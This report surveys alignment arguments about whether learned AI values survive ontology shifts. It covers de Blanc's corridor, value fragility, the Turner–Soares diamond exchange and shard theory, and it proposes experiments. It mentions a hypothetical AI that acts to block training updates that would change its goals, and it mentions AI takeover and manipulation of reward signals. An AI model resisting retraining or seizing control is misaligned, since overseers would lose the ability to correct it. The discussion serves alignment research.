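# Rival predictions about learned values under induced ontology shift, and the experiments that separate them

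## What an induced ontology shift is and what is in dispute

In artificial intelligence research, an ontology is the set of entities, properties and relations that a system uses to represent the world. A chess program's ontology, for example, contains pieces, squares and legal moves. An ontology shift is a change in that set, and it is induced if an experimenter causes it by editing the system, retraining it or altering its environment.

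Such shifts matter because AI systems also acquire values, and a value has to be about something. A learned value is an influence on choices, acquired in training, that favours certain outcomes across many contexts. Its referent is the thing in the world it is about. If training has led a robot to favour clean dishes, and the robot later represents its kitchen without a concept of a dish, it is unclear what the robot will then favour.

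Writers on AI alignment disagree about what an ontology shift does to learned values. Some expect it to break or redirect them, arguing that small errors in a value can have very large effects. Others expect most values to survive, arguing either that networks learn values and concepts together or that any good model of the world will contain much the same concepts. For convenience, this report calls the two sides the "fragile-values camp" and the "robust-values camp", though neither side uses these names for itself and each includes several positions.

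### A new belief and a new set of concepts

Suppose a system that controls the sluices of a river basin has learned to keep lakes full. When a gauge reads zero, the system concludes that a lake is empty and opens a sluice upstream. Its behaviour has changed, perhaps a lot, but its concepts and its value have stayed the same. This is a belief-mediated change, because the new belief explains all of the change in behaviour.

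Now suppose engineers replace the system's model of the basin with one that represents water as a field of flows, with a speed and direction at every point and no boundaries. This model contains no lakes, so "keep lakes full" doesn't refer to anything until some process inside the system determines which patterns of flow count as a lake. The system might treat regions where water lingers as lakes and carry on as before. It might start to value slow water in general and dam streams. Or the old value might stop influencing its choices at all.

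The two cases are less distinct than the example suggests, because "There are no lakes" is a sentence in the old vocabulary, and a system could accept it as one more surprising belief. The second case is an ontology shift because the old vocabulary has no way to state what exists instead. Whether a change counts as a shift therefore depends on how much the system could already express. A language model trained on a large share of written text has probably encountered both the lake vocabulary and the flow vocabulary, so teaching it hydrology may only change which of two familiar sets of concepts it uses.

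### De Blanc's corridor

The problem gets its name from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). De Blanc considers an agent with a utility function, U, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's model of the world, O₀, with higher numbers for better states. U is defined only for states of O₀. If the agent comes to regard a different model, O₁, as more accurate, U assigns no number to any of the states the agent now thinks it might be in.

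De Blanc gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent computes temperature from the movement of atoms. Atoms are not fundamental in a quantum model, and if the model doesn't refer to them at all, the agent lacks the inputs for this computation. Eight years later, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still listed ontological crises among the open problems for agents that are smaller than the world they have to model.

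One way around the difficulty is to define utility over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the reward signal it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the environment, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

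His own remedy is to use a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, and to give the new state the utility that U gave its counterpart. The translated utility function is U∘φ. φ can also map a new state to several old ones, each with a probability, in which case the new state's utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs.

The work lies in finding φ. De Blanc restricts himself to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. A table of probabilities Tˣ describes the movement for each action x, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models share the same actions and observations, because the agent's body has not changed, and this common interface is what makes a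 translation possible. De Blanc looks for φ together with a companion φ⁻¹ that runs from old states to new ones (it need not be a true inverse), such that either model can stand in for the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there, translate back, and the result should match what the new model would have predicted directly. Predicted observations should match too. The best pair minimises

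Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of each table. (The formula as printed has an extra factor in the observation terms and does not multiply out; this version follows the paper's prose.)

De Blanc tries the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and it can step left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple hill-climbing program, started ten times from random values, found several local optima, and the best of them gave this φ:

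| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Composing U with φ gives utility 1 for the new fifth square and 0 for the rest. The agent still prefers the right end, which matches intuition.

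That good result depends partly on the choice of goal. Each row of the table is also the translated utility function of an agent whose only goal was to stand on that old square. An agent that wanted the third square ends up with utility 1 for the new fourth square and about one half for the new third, so its goal now covers two squares instead of one. The ends of the corridor are preserved because each has its own observation, while the interior squares all look alike to the agent. De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting state, but a round trip from the middle of the five squares returns to it with probability only 0.276 and lands on one of its neighbours most of the time.

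The corridor also shows why even a simple value can have an unclear referent. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square in the four-square model but different squares in the five-square model, and nothing in the old utility function determines which one it referred to. De Blanc concedes that the agent might stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected, but he thinks this is barely plausible.

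He calls the method ad hoc, limited to one class of models and intractable for large ones. He also notes that one could drop the distinction between not knowing which model is right and not knowing which state the world is in. A programmer would then write a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and leave the agent to generalise to the others.

### Values that nobody wrote down

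That last suggestion is closer than the corridor to the systems that experimenters now study. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Training sets the adjustable numbers in the chain, called weights. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. A representation is a pattern in the activations that tracks some feature of the input, such as the presence of a lake. Training covers some situations and leaves the network to generalise to others. Nobody writes down a list of states or a utility function over them, so de Blanc's procedure has no U to translate. An experimenter has only the network's choices and internal representations as evidence.

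In notes to the *Table of Contents* of his collected essays, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argues against treating the training reward as U. On his account, reward works rather like a learning rate for each piece of experience. It changes the circuits that drive decisions, and those circuits serve as the trained system's values. They are also tied to situations. In Turner's example, the circuits that make a person care about a friend, Bill, probably formed when Bill was in view, so they are especially likely to fire when Bill is in view again. Turner counts his team's later experiments on a maze-solving network as strong evidence that AI systems learn such blends of situation-dependent goals, but experiments on a maze-solving network are limited evidence about large language models.

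If values take this form, an ontology shift is harder to detect than it would be in de Blanc's agent, where a utility function without the right inputs returns nothing and a programmer would notice. A network always produces some output, so when a value has lost its referent, the resulting choices may look like the expression of a different value or like ordinary incompetence. It is just as easy to mistake an intact value for a lost one, because a circuit that is inactive in an unfamiliar situation may be undamaged and may activate again when familiar cues return.

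De Blanc could also replace O₀ with O₁ and hold U fixed while he worked out the translation. In a network, however, the same weights may encode both concepts and values, so an intervention aimed at a concept can change a value directly, without an ontology shift.

### Fragility as sensitivity

The dispute over whether values are fragile predates the experiments, and much of it concerned values that somebody tries to write down. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace questions the traditional claim that even a slightly wrong description of human values will lead to a worthless future. The usual examples are descriptions that omit a whole ingredient, such as consciousness or boredom, which she compares to describing a face by hand and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that learns faces from examples also makes errors, but its faces mostly look very much like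 faces, and she expects the errors in learned values to be similarly tolerable. A commenter replied that another part of the AI might find and exploit the errors in a learned model of morality, as happens with adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a network).

Grace and the commenter can both be right because they vary different things. Fragility measures how much an outcome changes when something else changes by a given amount. The question "are values fragile?" has no answer until someone specifies what changes, how it changes and what stays fixed. Grace varies the source of the error, from a careless author to a learning algorithm, while the commenter keeps the error fixed and increases the pressure on it.

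Whether values are robust to small changes depends on how the size of a change is measured. Let u be the original utility function and u′ an altered copy, and suppose that a system picks whichever available outcome is best according to u′. If u′ never differs from u by more than ε, the outcome it picks falls short of the true best by at most 2ε, because u′ can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. Values are robust to such changes, however hard the system optimises. *Formalizing the fragility of values* grants that small changes usually have small effects, but points out that if a minus sign is put in front of an accurate description of human values, strong optimisation produces the worst possible outcome. The minus sign adds only one character to the description but enormously changes the numbers assigned to outcomes.

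An ontology shift complicates that choice, because concepts partly determine what counts as close. Two situations that a person would call nearly identical may be far apart in a network's activations, and the shift may change that distance. Researchers also need to specify which outcome they are measuring. In *So8res's Shortform*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he suspects that small changes in an AI's initial drives can greatly change what those drives settle into after reflection. An experiment that records a model's choices an hour after an edit doesn't measure where its drives settle after reflection, so it could find robustness without contradicting him.

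### Editing, retraining and changing the environment

Model editing changes a trained model's weights or activations to alter one fact, concept or judgment. The experimenter finds the weights or activations that seem to represent the target and overwrites them. Changes to weights persist, while changes to activations last only as long as the experimenter applies them. In the river-basin system, an experimenter might suppress the representation that responds to lakes and watch what the sluices do. Editing gives the tightest control over what changes, but only if the experimenter has found the right weights or activations and they represent little else.

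Retraining, which practitioners call finetuning, trains an already trained model further on many new examples. The procedure measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. In one variant, synthetic document finetuning, the experimenter generates documents that treat a chosen claim as true and trains the model on them so that it comes to believe the claim. Engineers could finetune the river-basin system on thousands of reports that describe water only as flow. The new concepts may then spread through the model's reasoning, which a local edit may not achieve. But training can change any of the weights, including those behind the value under study.

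Changing the environment alters what the system encounters but not its weights. For an agent in a simulated world, this may mean a new layout, new objects or new physical rules. For a language model, the environment includes the prompt, the text it receives before it answers, which can introduce an unfamiliar vocabulary and require the model to reason in it. The river-basin system might be placed in a delta where no body of water has an edge. This intervention doesn't damage the learned value, because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the system may keep sorting the delta into lakes, badly, in which case it has received a strange input without changing its ontology.

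## What the fragile-values camp predicts

People who call values fragile may mean that a small error in a value leads to a large loss when a powerful system optimises for it. They may mean that some values stop making sense once an agent understands the world better. Or they may mean that when an agent reflects on a mixture of learned drives, the result depends on details nobody controls. Experimenters need to keep these claims apart, because one could be true and the others false. The first claim is about how much is lost when a value is wrong, whatever made it wrong, so only the other two concern what an ontology shift does to a value.

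### Small errors under strong optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the claim about optimisation in his essay *Value is Fragile*. Elsewhere he imagines an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. If someone begins to mutate it, he expects the world created by the corresponding AI to lose value rapidly. A powerful optimiser looks for whatever scores best on the mutated specification, and it may find this in extreme cases that the original would score completely differently, even though the two versions give the same scores in ordinary life.

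Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reconstructs the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reconstruction, current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to reward. Such an AI will most want a world that humans find nearly worthless. If it is superintelligent, it could take over and bring that world about.

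Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values lead to a nearly worthless world, but only for an AI that has long-term goals about how the world turns out and optimises for them extremely hard. He denies that anyone needs to build one. A system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could have quite alien motivations and still be safe, much as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no person would make.

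This argument doesn't depend on agents changing their concepts. An ontology shift is only one possible source of error. Even strong optimisation causes a large loss only if the system's value differs widely from the right one on some outcomes. Translating the value into new concepts may create such differences, because training never tested the translated value on those outcomes. But an experiment that finds only small changes in behaviour after a shift doesn't refute Yudkowsky unless the model was optimising hard.

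### Values that a better model leaves undefined

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Max Tegmark (2014) describes a tension between keeping a goal and improving a model of the world, both of which help an AI achieve the goal. A better model may show that the goal is undefined. Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then attains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark doesn't claim to know what it would do next. He thinks "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could also turn out to be undefined. In his view, the only programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities such as energy or entropy, and he has no reason to think any of them desirable.

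The example of souls supports a weaker claim than this. An AI that keeps the concept of a soul can conclude that the number of souls in heaven will be zero whatever it does. All its options then score the same on that value, so the value no longer affects its choices. But this is a belief-mediated change unless the new model cannot express the question. A goal also doesn't become undefined just because nobody can state it in terms of particles. One lake can be fuller than another even though no exact list of molecules defines either lake. A value only needs to be defined well enough to rank the options an agent actually has. Tegmark's argument is strongest where a new model distinguishes cases that the old one lumped together, and the agent has to choose between them.

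Tegmark's evidence from human life is thin. People abandon childhood goals as they learn, and he suggests there may be hints that more intelligent people change their goals more readily, but he gives no data. One objection is that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics, though that taste presumably never depended on what atoms are. Many religious people's goals do depend on God, and people who stop believing sometimes change their goals a great deal.

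Richard Ngo (2022), in *Science-informed normativity*, asks whether people's values move together or apart as their ontologies improve, and gives an example of each. In the example of values moving apart, two people with almost the same objection to coercion start to think of a person as a collection of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. They then have to decide whether it counts as coercion when the moral subagent uses guilt to push the others around. One decides that it doesn't and carries on as before, while the other decides that it does and stops forcing themselves to be good.

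In the other example, an egoist who cares only about their own pleasure and a utilitarian who cares about everyone's both accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to revise, but the egoist no longer has a concept of a single future self. A reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are partly them, which brings their values closer to the utilitarian's.

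So Ngo's position implies that an ontology shift scatters values that have several reasonable translations in the new ontology, but not that every shift scatters values. The same difference appeared in de Blanc's corridor, where the right end had one obvious counterpart and the third square had two. Ngo also notes that an agent could always pretend to have its old ontology and act on its old values, so any prediction depends on which translations count as reasonable. He says he has defended the divergent end of the spectrum elsewhere, but that functional decision theory moved him towards the convergent end. In that theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a function that other agents may also be running, which can lead a selfish agent to choose much as an altruist would.

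Elsewhere Ngo argues, more pessimistically, that human values generalise rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which are themselves evolved proxies for reproductive success. Rules of thumb tend to use limited, messy concepts that hold up badly as understanding improves. For example, someone who objects to betting may find the objection hard to maintain after learning that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Ngo worries that happiness may be a similar case. A commenter replied that buying groceries is still different from gambling, whatever the two have in common. That seems right, and it limits the argument, because a new general concept doesn't always replace the narrower one it covers.

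### Ruthenis's reply

Thane Ruthenis, another AI alignment writer, responded to Ngo's argument by claiming that real values survive ontology shifts intact. He considers someone who professes to value faith in God and then learns that there is no God. That person may value faith for its own sake and refuse to give it up. They may have valued something that came with faith, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, and now pursue that directly. Or they may have valued an accurate picture of the world and sincerely believed that God was part of it. Ruthenis says no value has changed in any of these cases. He adds that people didn't stop valuing one another when they learned that people are collections of atoms.

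Another participant asked Ruthenis about a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that nothing in its universe has experiences. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to the robot and saw no difficulty for his view. He also faced the objection that a believer who loses faith becomes a new agent that the old one would never accept as its successor. He answered that even in such a crisis, a person's terminal values (those held for their own sake) guide how the person rebuilds their world model and are the main predictor of what they pursue afterwards.

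Experiments can test whether terminal values guide the rebuilding. If they do, values measured before a shift should predict choices after it, and should do so better than incidental details such as the wording that introduced the new concepts. Ruthenis also suggests that robustness to ontology shifts might be what defines a value, in which case no experiment could find a fragile one.

The measurement has to come before the ontology shift, because afterwards the two sides can describe the same behaviour differently. When the former believer pursues a sense of purpose, someone who agrees with Ngo can say that the value has acquired a new object, and Ruthenis can say that purpose was its object all along. To find out who is right, someone would have had to offer the believer faith and purpose, each without the other, while they still believed.

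### The diamond exchange

Turner and Soares argued about a more mechanical case. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner tells a story about a five-stage plan to train an AI to make large numbers of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and for the purposes of the story he doesn't mind if the AI kills everyone. Following shard theory, he calls the AI's situation-dependent values "shards".

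1. Engineers train a large network to predict many kinds of data and then to imitate people carrying out tasks in simulation. The data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people head for diamonds because they want them. The network should emerge with a concept of a diamond close to the human one.
2. The engineers reward the AI when it goes near a diamond. Because the network already represents diamonds, a simple change to its weights produces the rule "if a diamond is near, approach it". So that the AI doesn't learn to approach shiny things in general, they sometimes swap the diamond for another object and penalise the approach.
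3. They set harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, each with a diamond and a reward at the end. They also offer gambles that reward the AI for preferring a chance of five diamonds to a certain two. The diamond shard contributes to success in all of these tasks, so training strengthens it more than any other.
4. The AI comes to understand its own training. It can now foresee that some updates would weaken its pursuit of diamonds, and it acts to prevent them because they would lead to fewer diamonds.
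5. The shards settle their conflicts in what Turner calls a "values handshake". Until now the AI might have passed up a hundred distant diamonds to go and look at a few nearby ones. If it collects the distant diamonds first and looks at the nearby ones later, both shards do better. The AI removes such waste by modifying itself and ends up with one stable utility function.

Turner addresses ontology shift in the third stage, where the AI keeps learning about the world and may develop concepts of matter that no human has. He expects the old diamond concept to survive because the circuits that use it already earn reward, so training is unlikely to replace them. He is less sure about the AI's concept of itself. One of his open questions is what happens when an AI that thought it was a robot with a body learns that it is running on a scattered group of servers. "Near" would then need a new meaning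 for a shard that favours being near diamonds.

Soares first objected that the plan wouldn't produce a capable AI. He argued that rewarding the AI only for diamonds will train a simple robot that steers towards them, and that environments that require thought will also reinforce goals about understanding the world or using memory efficiently. His second objection was that even if the AI acquires a goal about diamonds, it will also acquire many others, such as goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond rather than whether the diamond exists.

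Turner's swaps partly answer the objection about correlates. They can separate diamonds from glass if the engineers think to try glass, but the objection still applies to every correlate that nobody thought to test. Turner lists "being near diamonds" and "seeing diamonds" among the influences his finished AI would have, so he and Soares disagree less about whether correlates will form than about which of them will govern the AI's choices. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't directly give humans a motive to increase genetic fitness because early humans had no concept of it, whereas language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from text before anyone trains them to be honest or helpful. This favours Turner because it makes those concepts more likely to shape the resulting motives, though it doesn't guarantee it.

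Soares's remaining objection is that the correlates ruin the plan once the AI reflects. He finds only the idea that the AI will be able to tell that it has shards in Turner's account of reflection, and no argument that it will settle on diamonds. The handshake doesn't provide that argument, because many different agreements would leave the shards better off than getting in each other's way, and those agreements would produce very different numbers of diamonds. Turner says that the handshake takes place among whichever shards are active at the time, so its terms may depend on where the AI is when it reflects.

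Soares and Turner were also partly arguing about different targets. Soares wanted to know how to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing. In a note added in December 2022, Turner called that extremely hard and said that his story aims only at an AI that makes a great many diamonds. Soares's objection about reflection is strongest against the first aim, but it also applies to the second if the values the AI settles on after reflection might not include diamonds at all.

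### Reflection as an amplifier

Soares gives his fullest account of reflection in *Niceness is unnatural*, which argues against expecting AIs to learn kindness from training that rewards it. In one example, an AI is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. When the AI notices this inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to distant people, or it might decide that the camera shouldn't matter and drop the kindness. In another example, an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but not when it reasons abstractly about game theory. It concludes that the game theory is correct and replaces its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose.

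The strength of a drive before reflection is poor evidence that the drive will survive reflection. Soares describes a person who greatly enjoys being snide about a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person may side with the unease. Soares concedes that his specific examples are implausible and rests his case on the general claim that small differences in how an agent resolves its internal conflicts can lead to large differences in what it finally does.

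Whether that happens depends on the kind of conflict. Suppose an AI divides ten hours between collecting diamonds and looking at them, and chooses the plan with the highest weighted total, where collecting has a weight of w and looking has a weight of 1 − w. If every hour is worth as much as the last, the AI spends all ten hours collecting when w is 0.51 and none when w is 0.49. If returns diminish, so that h hours of either activity are worth √h, the same weights give collecting about 5.2 hours and 4.8 hours. Reflection turns a small difference into a large one in the first case and barely changes it in the second. Kindness that an AI must either extend or discard resembles the first case, while a mixture of goals that it can pursue side by side resembles the second.

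Reflection may also shrink differences, as it did for Ngo's egoist and utilitarian. Carlsmith expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values after reflection. He separates this from fragility under optimisation, since a wide range of starting points could lead to the same final values even if slightly different final values led to very different worlds. But his expectation is about people, while Soares's argument is about minds that resolve their conflicts by unfamiliar methods.

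Turner's fourth stage suggests that an AI that values diamonds has a reason to avoid any reflection that would make it value something else. But it can do this only if it can predict where its reflection will lead. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that can already revise its values but can't yet foresee the results.

### Predictions for edits, retraining and new environments

Tegmark, Ngo and Soares did not state predictions for experiments on neural networks, but several follow from their arguments. During training, the intended referent of a value occurs together with its correlates, as full lakes in the river-basin system occur with high gauge readings and slow water. Networks that respond to different mixtures of these features may earn much the same reward. Which mixture a network learns depends partly on chance, including the seed, a number that fixes the random choices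 in training, such as the starting weights. An ontology shift can separate the referent from its correlates, and copies of the system trained from different seeds may then behave differently, even if they behaved identically before.

Let d be the share of matched choices on which two copies trained from different seeds disagree. The fragile-values camp should expect d to rise after an ontology shift, and to rise more than it does when the copies learn a new belief that disturbs their behaviour about as much. It should also expect that when the correlates conflict with the intended referent, choices will often follow the correlates. If the copies then reflect on the conflicts in their own values, the camp should expect d to rise again. Ngo's examples suggest that the rise should be largest for values with several reasonable translations into the new concepts, and small or absent for values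 with only one.

If an experimenter edits the river-basin system to suppress its representation of lakes, the camp should expect some copies to keep responding to gauges, others to slow water, and others to neither. Slightly different edits to the same copy might also leave it responding to different things. Damage from the edit could cause the same variety, so variety alone is weak evidence for the camp's view. A copy that competently pursues full gauges in basins without lakes would be better evidence, because a damaged system is unlikely to pursue a new goal well.

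Ngo's example about coercion translates almost directly into a retraining experiment. An experimenter could train several copies of a language model to refuse to coerce people, then finetune them on documents that describe each person as a collection of subagents. The copies should disagree more about whether guilt is coercion than about whether threats are. The documents' wording should also matter. Two sets that teach the same ontology in different words might lead to different interpretations of coercion, since the old value doesn't determine which one to adopt. If the shift instead concerned personal identity, Ngo's argument implies that copies that started out as egoists and utilitarians should move closer together.

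A changed environment can only reveal an attachment to a correlate that already existed. If copies that all kept lakes full in the basin are moved to a delta without distinct lakes, they should turn out to have been tracking different things. Turner's question about the robot and the servers suggests another test, in which an agent trained to stay near an object learns that it controls several bodies. The camp should expect some copies to keep one body near the object, others to bring all of them, and others to lose interest.

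### Present models and later ones

The predictions about correlates and seeds apply to any trained network, including present ones. Tegmark's argument is harder to test on present language models because it is hard to give them a truly new ontology. The prediction about reflection applies to them even less directly, because Soares is describing an AI that notices conflicts within itself and changes itself to resolve them. A present model can discuss its conflicts in text, but the discussion doesn't normally alter its weights, and any resolution it reaches may be lost when the conversation ends. Letting a model reason at length before it chooses is a usable substitute for reflection, though Soares could fairly call it a weak one.

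The record of present models is mixed. Carlsmith observes that good behaviour has generalised fairly well to situations unlike training, and that when models misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons a person could recognise, such as finishing a task. When he wrote his review, he had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange goal. He warned that this could change fast, and still thought it quite plausible that the models' underlying motives are alien. He also complains that worried observers count bad surprises as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the absence of more of them as evidence that it is easy.

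His complaint applies to experiments on ontology shift too. The camp's view would lose support if copies trained from many seeds agreed as closely after a confirmed shift as before it, and if their choices followed the intended referent wherever the experimenter had separated it from its correlates. This would be stronger evidence against the camp if the value had several reasonable translations, because the camp expects the most disagreement there. Soares's view in particular would lose support if copies agreed more the longer they reflected, across many values and several ways of prompting the reflection. He could reply that present models don't reflect in the sense he means, but then a result in which copies drift apart couldn't support him either.

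## Three accounts on which learned values can survive

The robust values hypothesis states that human values have a privileged core with a broad "basin of attraction" around it. The core is, roughly, the part of human values that people would be happy for arbitrarily capable systems to optimise for. The basin contains other sets of values that a system could safely optimise for instead, and the larger the basin, the more robust the values. The hypothesis also holds that the core is a fairly natural abstraction. This could mean most learning algorithms capable of modelling the world will favour it, or that most efficient models of the world contain it in a simple form.

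If this is true, Yudkowsky's specification of happiness could change somewhat and still be a good goal. The hypothesis requires only that values near the core be acceptable where they are, not that they move towards it, as the word "basin" suggests. It therefore doesn't determine whether an ontology shift will leave a system inside the basin. A basin can be broad in one direction and narrow in another, there may be several basins, and a system may never have been in any of them. Predicting the result of an experiment requires an account of how a particular shift affects a particular value. The robust-values camp has two such accounts, the co-adaptation view and the natural-abstraction view. Either camp can adopt the third, the mechanism-based view.

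### Circuits and what they read

A circuit in a neural network is a group of weights that together carry out one computation. On the mechanism-based view, a value is a circuit that reads certain representations and makes some choices more likely and others less. An ontology shift affects the value only if it alters the representations that the circuit reads. This account supports the robust-values camp if most shifts leave those representations unchanged and the fragile-values camp if most shifts alter them, but it doesn't settle which is the case.

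The size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect on a learned value. Suppose one activation in the river-basin system tracks how full a lake is, another tracks how fast the water moves, and the value circuit reads only the first. If h is the vector of the two activations and r = (1, 0) is the direction the circuit reads, the circuit receives r·h, and a shift that adds Δ to h changes this signal by r·Δ. A shift of Δ = (0, 5) leaves the signal unchanged, but Δ = (−1, 0), which is one fifth as large, lowers the signal for a full lake from 1 to 0. Real circuits read many directions and respond non-linearly, but the overlap between the shift and the circuit's inputs still matters more than the size of the shift.

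The mechanism-based view predicts that editing the system to suppress the lake representation will stop the value from influencing choices if the circuit reads that representation. Suppressing an equally active representation that the circuit doesn't read should make no difference. If the circuit reads lakes, gauges and slow water, the system should still respond to gauges and slow water after the lake representation is suppressed. The fragile-values camp predicts the same result. The mechanism-based view also predicts that the value will return at once, without further training, when the experimenter removes the edit.

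Finetuning on documents about flow may build new representations beside the old ones. If descriptions of flow then fail to activate the old lake representation, the value circuit will be intact but inactive, and artificially activating that representation should make the system protect lakes again. Alternatively, finetuning may reuse the old representation for something else, such as standing eddies. The circuit would then favour eddies, and the system would pursue them competently. An experimenter could find out which has happened by measuring the representations before looking at the system's choices.

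In a changed environment, the value's influence should depend on how strongly the new inputs activate the representations the circuit reads, even where those representations are wrong. If a slow bend in the delta activates the lake representation, the system should protect the bend.

On this account, values fail when a shift changes a circuit's inputs and no other input compensates, or when training changes the circuit. They can also fail if the part of the network that plans actions changes so much that it no longer responds to the circuit's output. Values that depend on perception should survive a change of theory better than values that depend on the theory's terms. If a person's feeling of being loved is computed from smiles and tones of voice, learning that people are made of cells will hardly change it. But such a value is easy to satisfy with a convincing imitation of the cues, which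 was de Blanc's objection to defining utility over raw inputs.

The account is easy to misuse because large networks contain many possible circuits, and a researcher who looks for one after seeing the model's choices can probably find one that fits. The account makes real predictions only if the researcher identifies the circuit in one set of situations and uses it to predict choices in another. The editing experiments test whether researchers can do this reliably.

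### Values learned in several ontologies at once

On the co-adaptation view, which shard theorists hold, a learner has something like a probability distribution over ontologies rather than a single ontology, and it uses whichever seems to suit the situation. A surgeon may think of the same man as a friend at dinner and as a circulatory system in the operating theatre. When people learn quantum mechanics, they add a new ontology to the distribution and go on using the others. Their values have had to work across many ontologies since childhood, so those values can already generalise by the time a new one arrives. Shard theorists expect many kinds of learner to acquire this robustness, and they don't think evolution had to give people a special defence against ontological crises.

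This changes what it means for two agents to share a value. If each has a spread of versions of the value, used in different situations, there is no single true version for the other to match, and the two spreads can overlap a good deal without being identical. Small differences then look less dangerous, but this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument about optimisation, because a powerful optimiser may search for the very situations where the spreads don't overlap.

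The main evidence for the view is Ruthenis's observation that people still value one another after learning that they are made of atoms. But a person can know this and almost never use it, since thinking of a friend as a heap of atoms doesn't help anyone decide what to say to them. People still rely on the old concepts, so the example is a weak test of whether the value survives. The river-basin system can't fall back on its old model if engineers remove it and make the system operate the sluices with the new one. Some people also seem to go through real ontological crises. A defender can reply, much as Ruthenis did about the former believer, that these people lose only instrumental goals, but testing this reply also requires a measurement made before the crisis.

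On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023), Pope divided human values into two parts. One is a bias in the plans that come to mind. People who imagine getting someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters carrying her out, and probably don't think of an explosion that throws out her corpse. The other is a preference among the plans a person has thought of. An ontology shift could damage one part and spare the other. After learning the flow model, the river-basin system might never propose a plan that keeps lakes full, but still choose that plan from an experimenter's list. An experiment that uses only fixed options would then overstate how much of the value had survived.

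If values adjust as concepts change, gradual change should do less harm than abrupt change to the same final concepts. In a toy model, the concept of a lake is a direction in the network's activations, and the value circuit reads along its own direction. When the angle between the two is θ, the circuit receives cos θ of the full signal. If retraining rotates the concept by 90° in one step, the signal falls from 1 to 0. If it does so in nine steps of 10°, the first step reduces the signal only to 0.98. The value still guides choices, training still rewards those choices, and the resulting updates can turn the circuit towards the concept's new direction.

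Suppose each round of training halves the gap if the signal is at least 0.5 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, because a circuit that barely influences choices gets little credit for them. With one round after each step, the gap in the gradual case stays below 20° and ends at about 10°, where the signal is 0.98. In the abrupt case, the gap stays at 90° however long training continues.

This result depends on the threshold. If each round closed half the gap, however large it was, nine rounds after the abrupt change would reduce the gap to about 0.2°, which is smaller than the gap left by gradual change. Learning also has to keep pace with the change. If each round closed only a tenth of the gap, the last of the nine steps would widen it to 61°, where the signal is below 0.5 and the circuit stops adjusting. So co-adaptation predicts an advantage for gradual change only when a value has to influence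 choices to be reinforced and learning is fast relative to the steps.

"The same final concepts" must mean that both copies represent the world in the same way, while their value circuits can differ. It can't mean the same final weights, because two networks with identical weights behave identically. Training between the steps must also exercise the value. Nine small edits with no training between them add up to one large edit, so the view predicts no advantage for gradual change in that case. It also predicts no advantage when the environment changes while the weights stay fixed, unless the model can adapt by learning from the text in its context.

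Co-adaptation therefore predicts that a sudden edit will do harm, and that further training on tasks that reward the value will quickly repair the damage if the value still has some influence. Suppressing the concept used in one ontology should leave the value working in the others. For example, a language model might stop protecting "lakes" but still protect bodies of water described by their depth and shoreline.

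On this view, a value learned in many vocabularies should survive retraining better than one learned in a single vocabulary. The stage of training at which the value is learned should also matter. Pope said that language models are usually trained at length to predict text, then given a little reinforcement learning on relatively little data. He pointed to newer work that trained a model on human preferences throughout the prediction stage, which he thought was closer to how people learn. If co-adaptation is right, a value trained throughout that stage should survive an ontology shift better than the same value added at the end, even if the two are equally strong before the shift.

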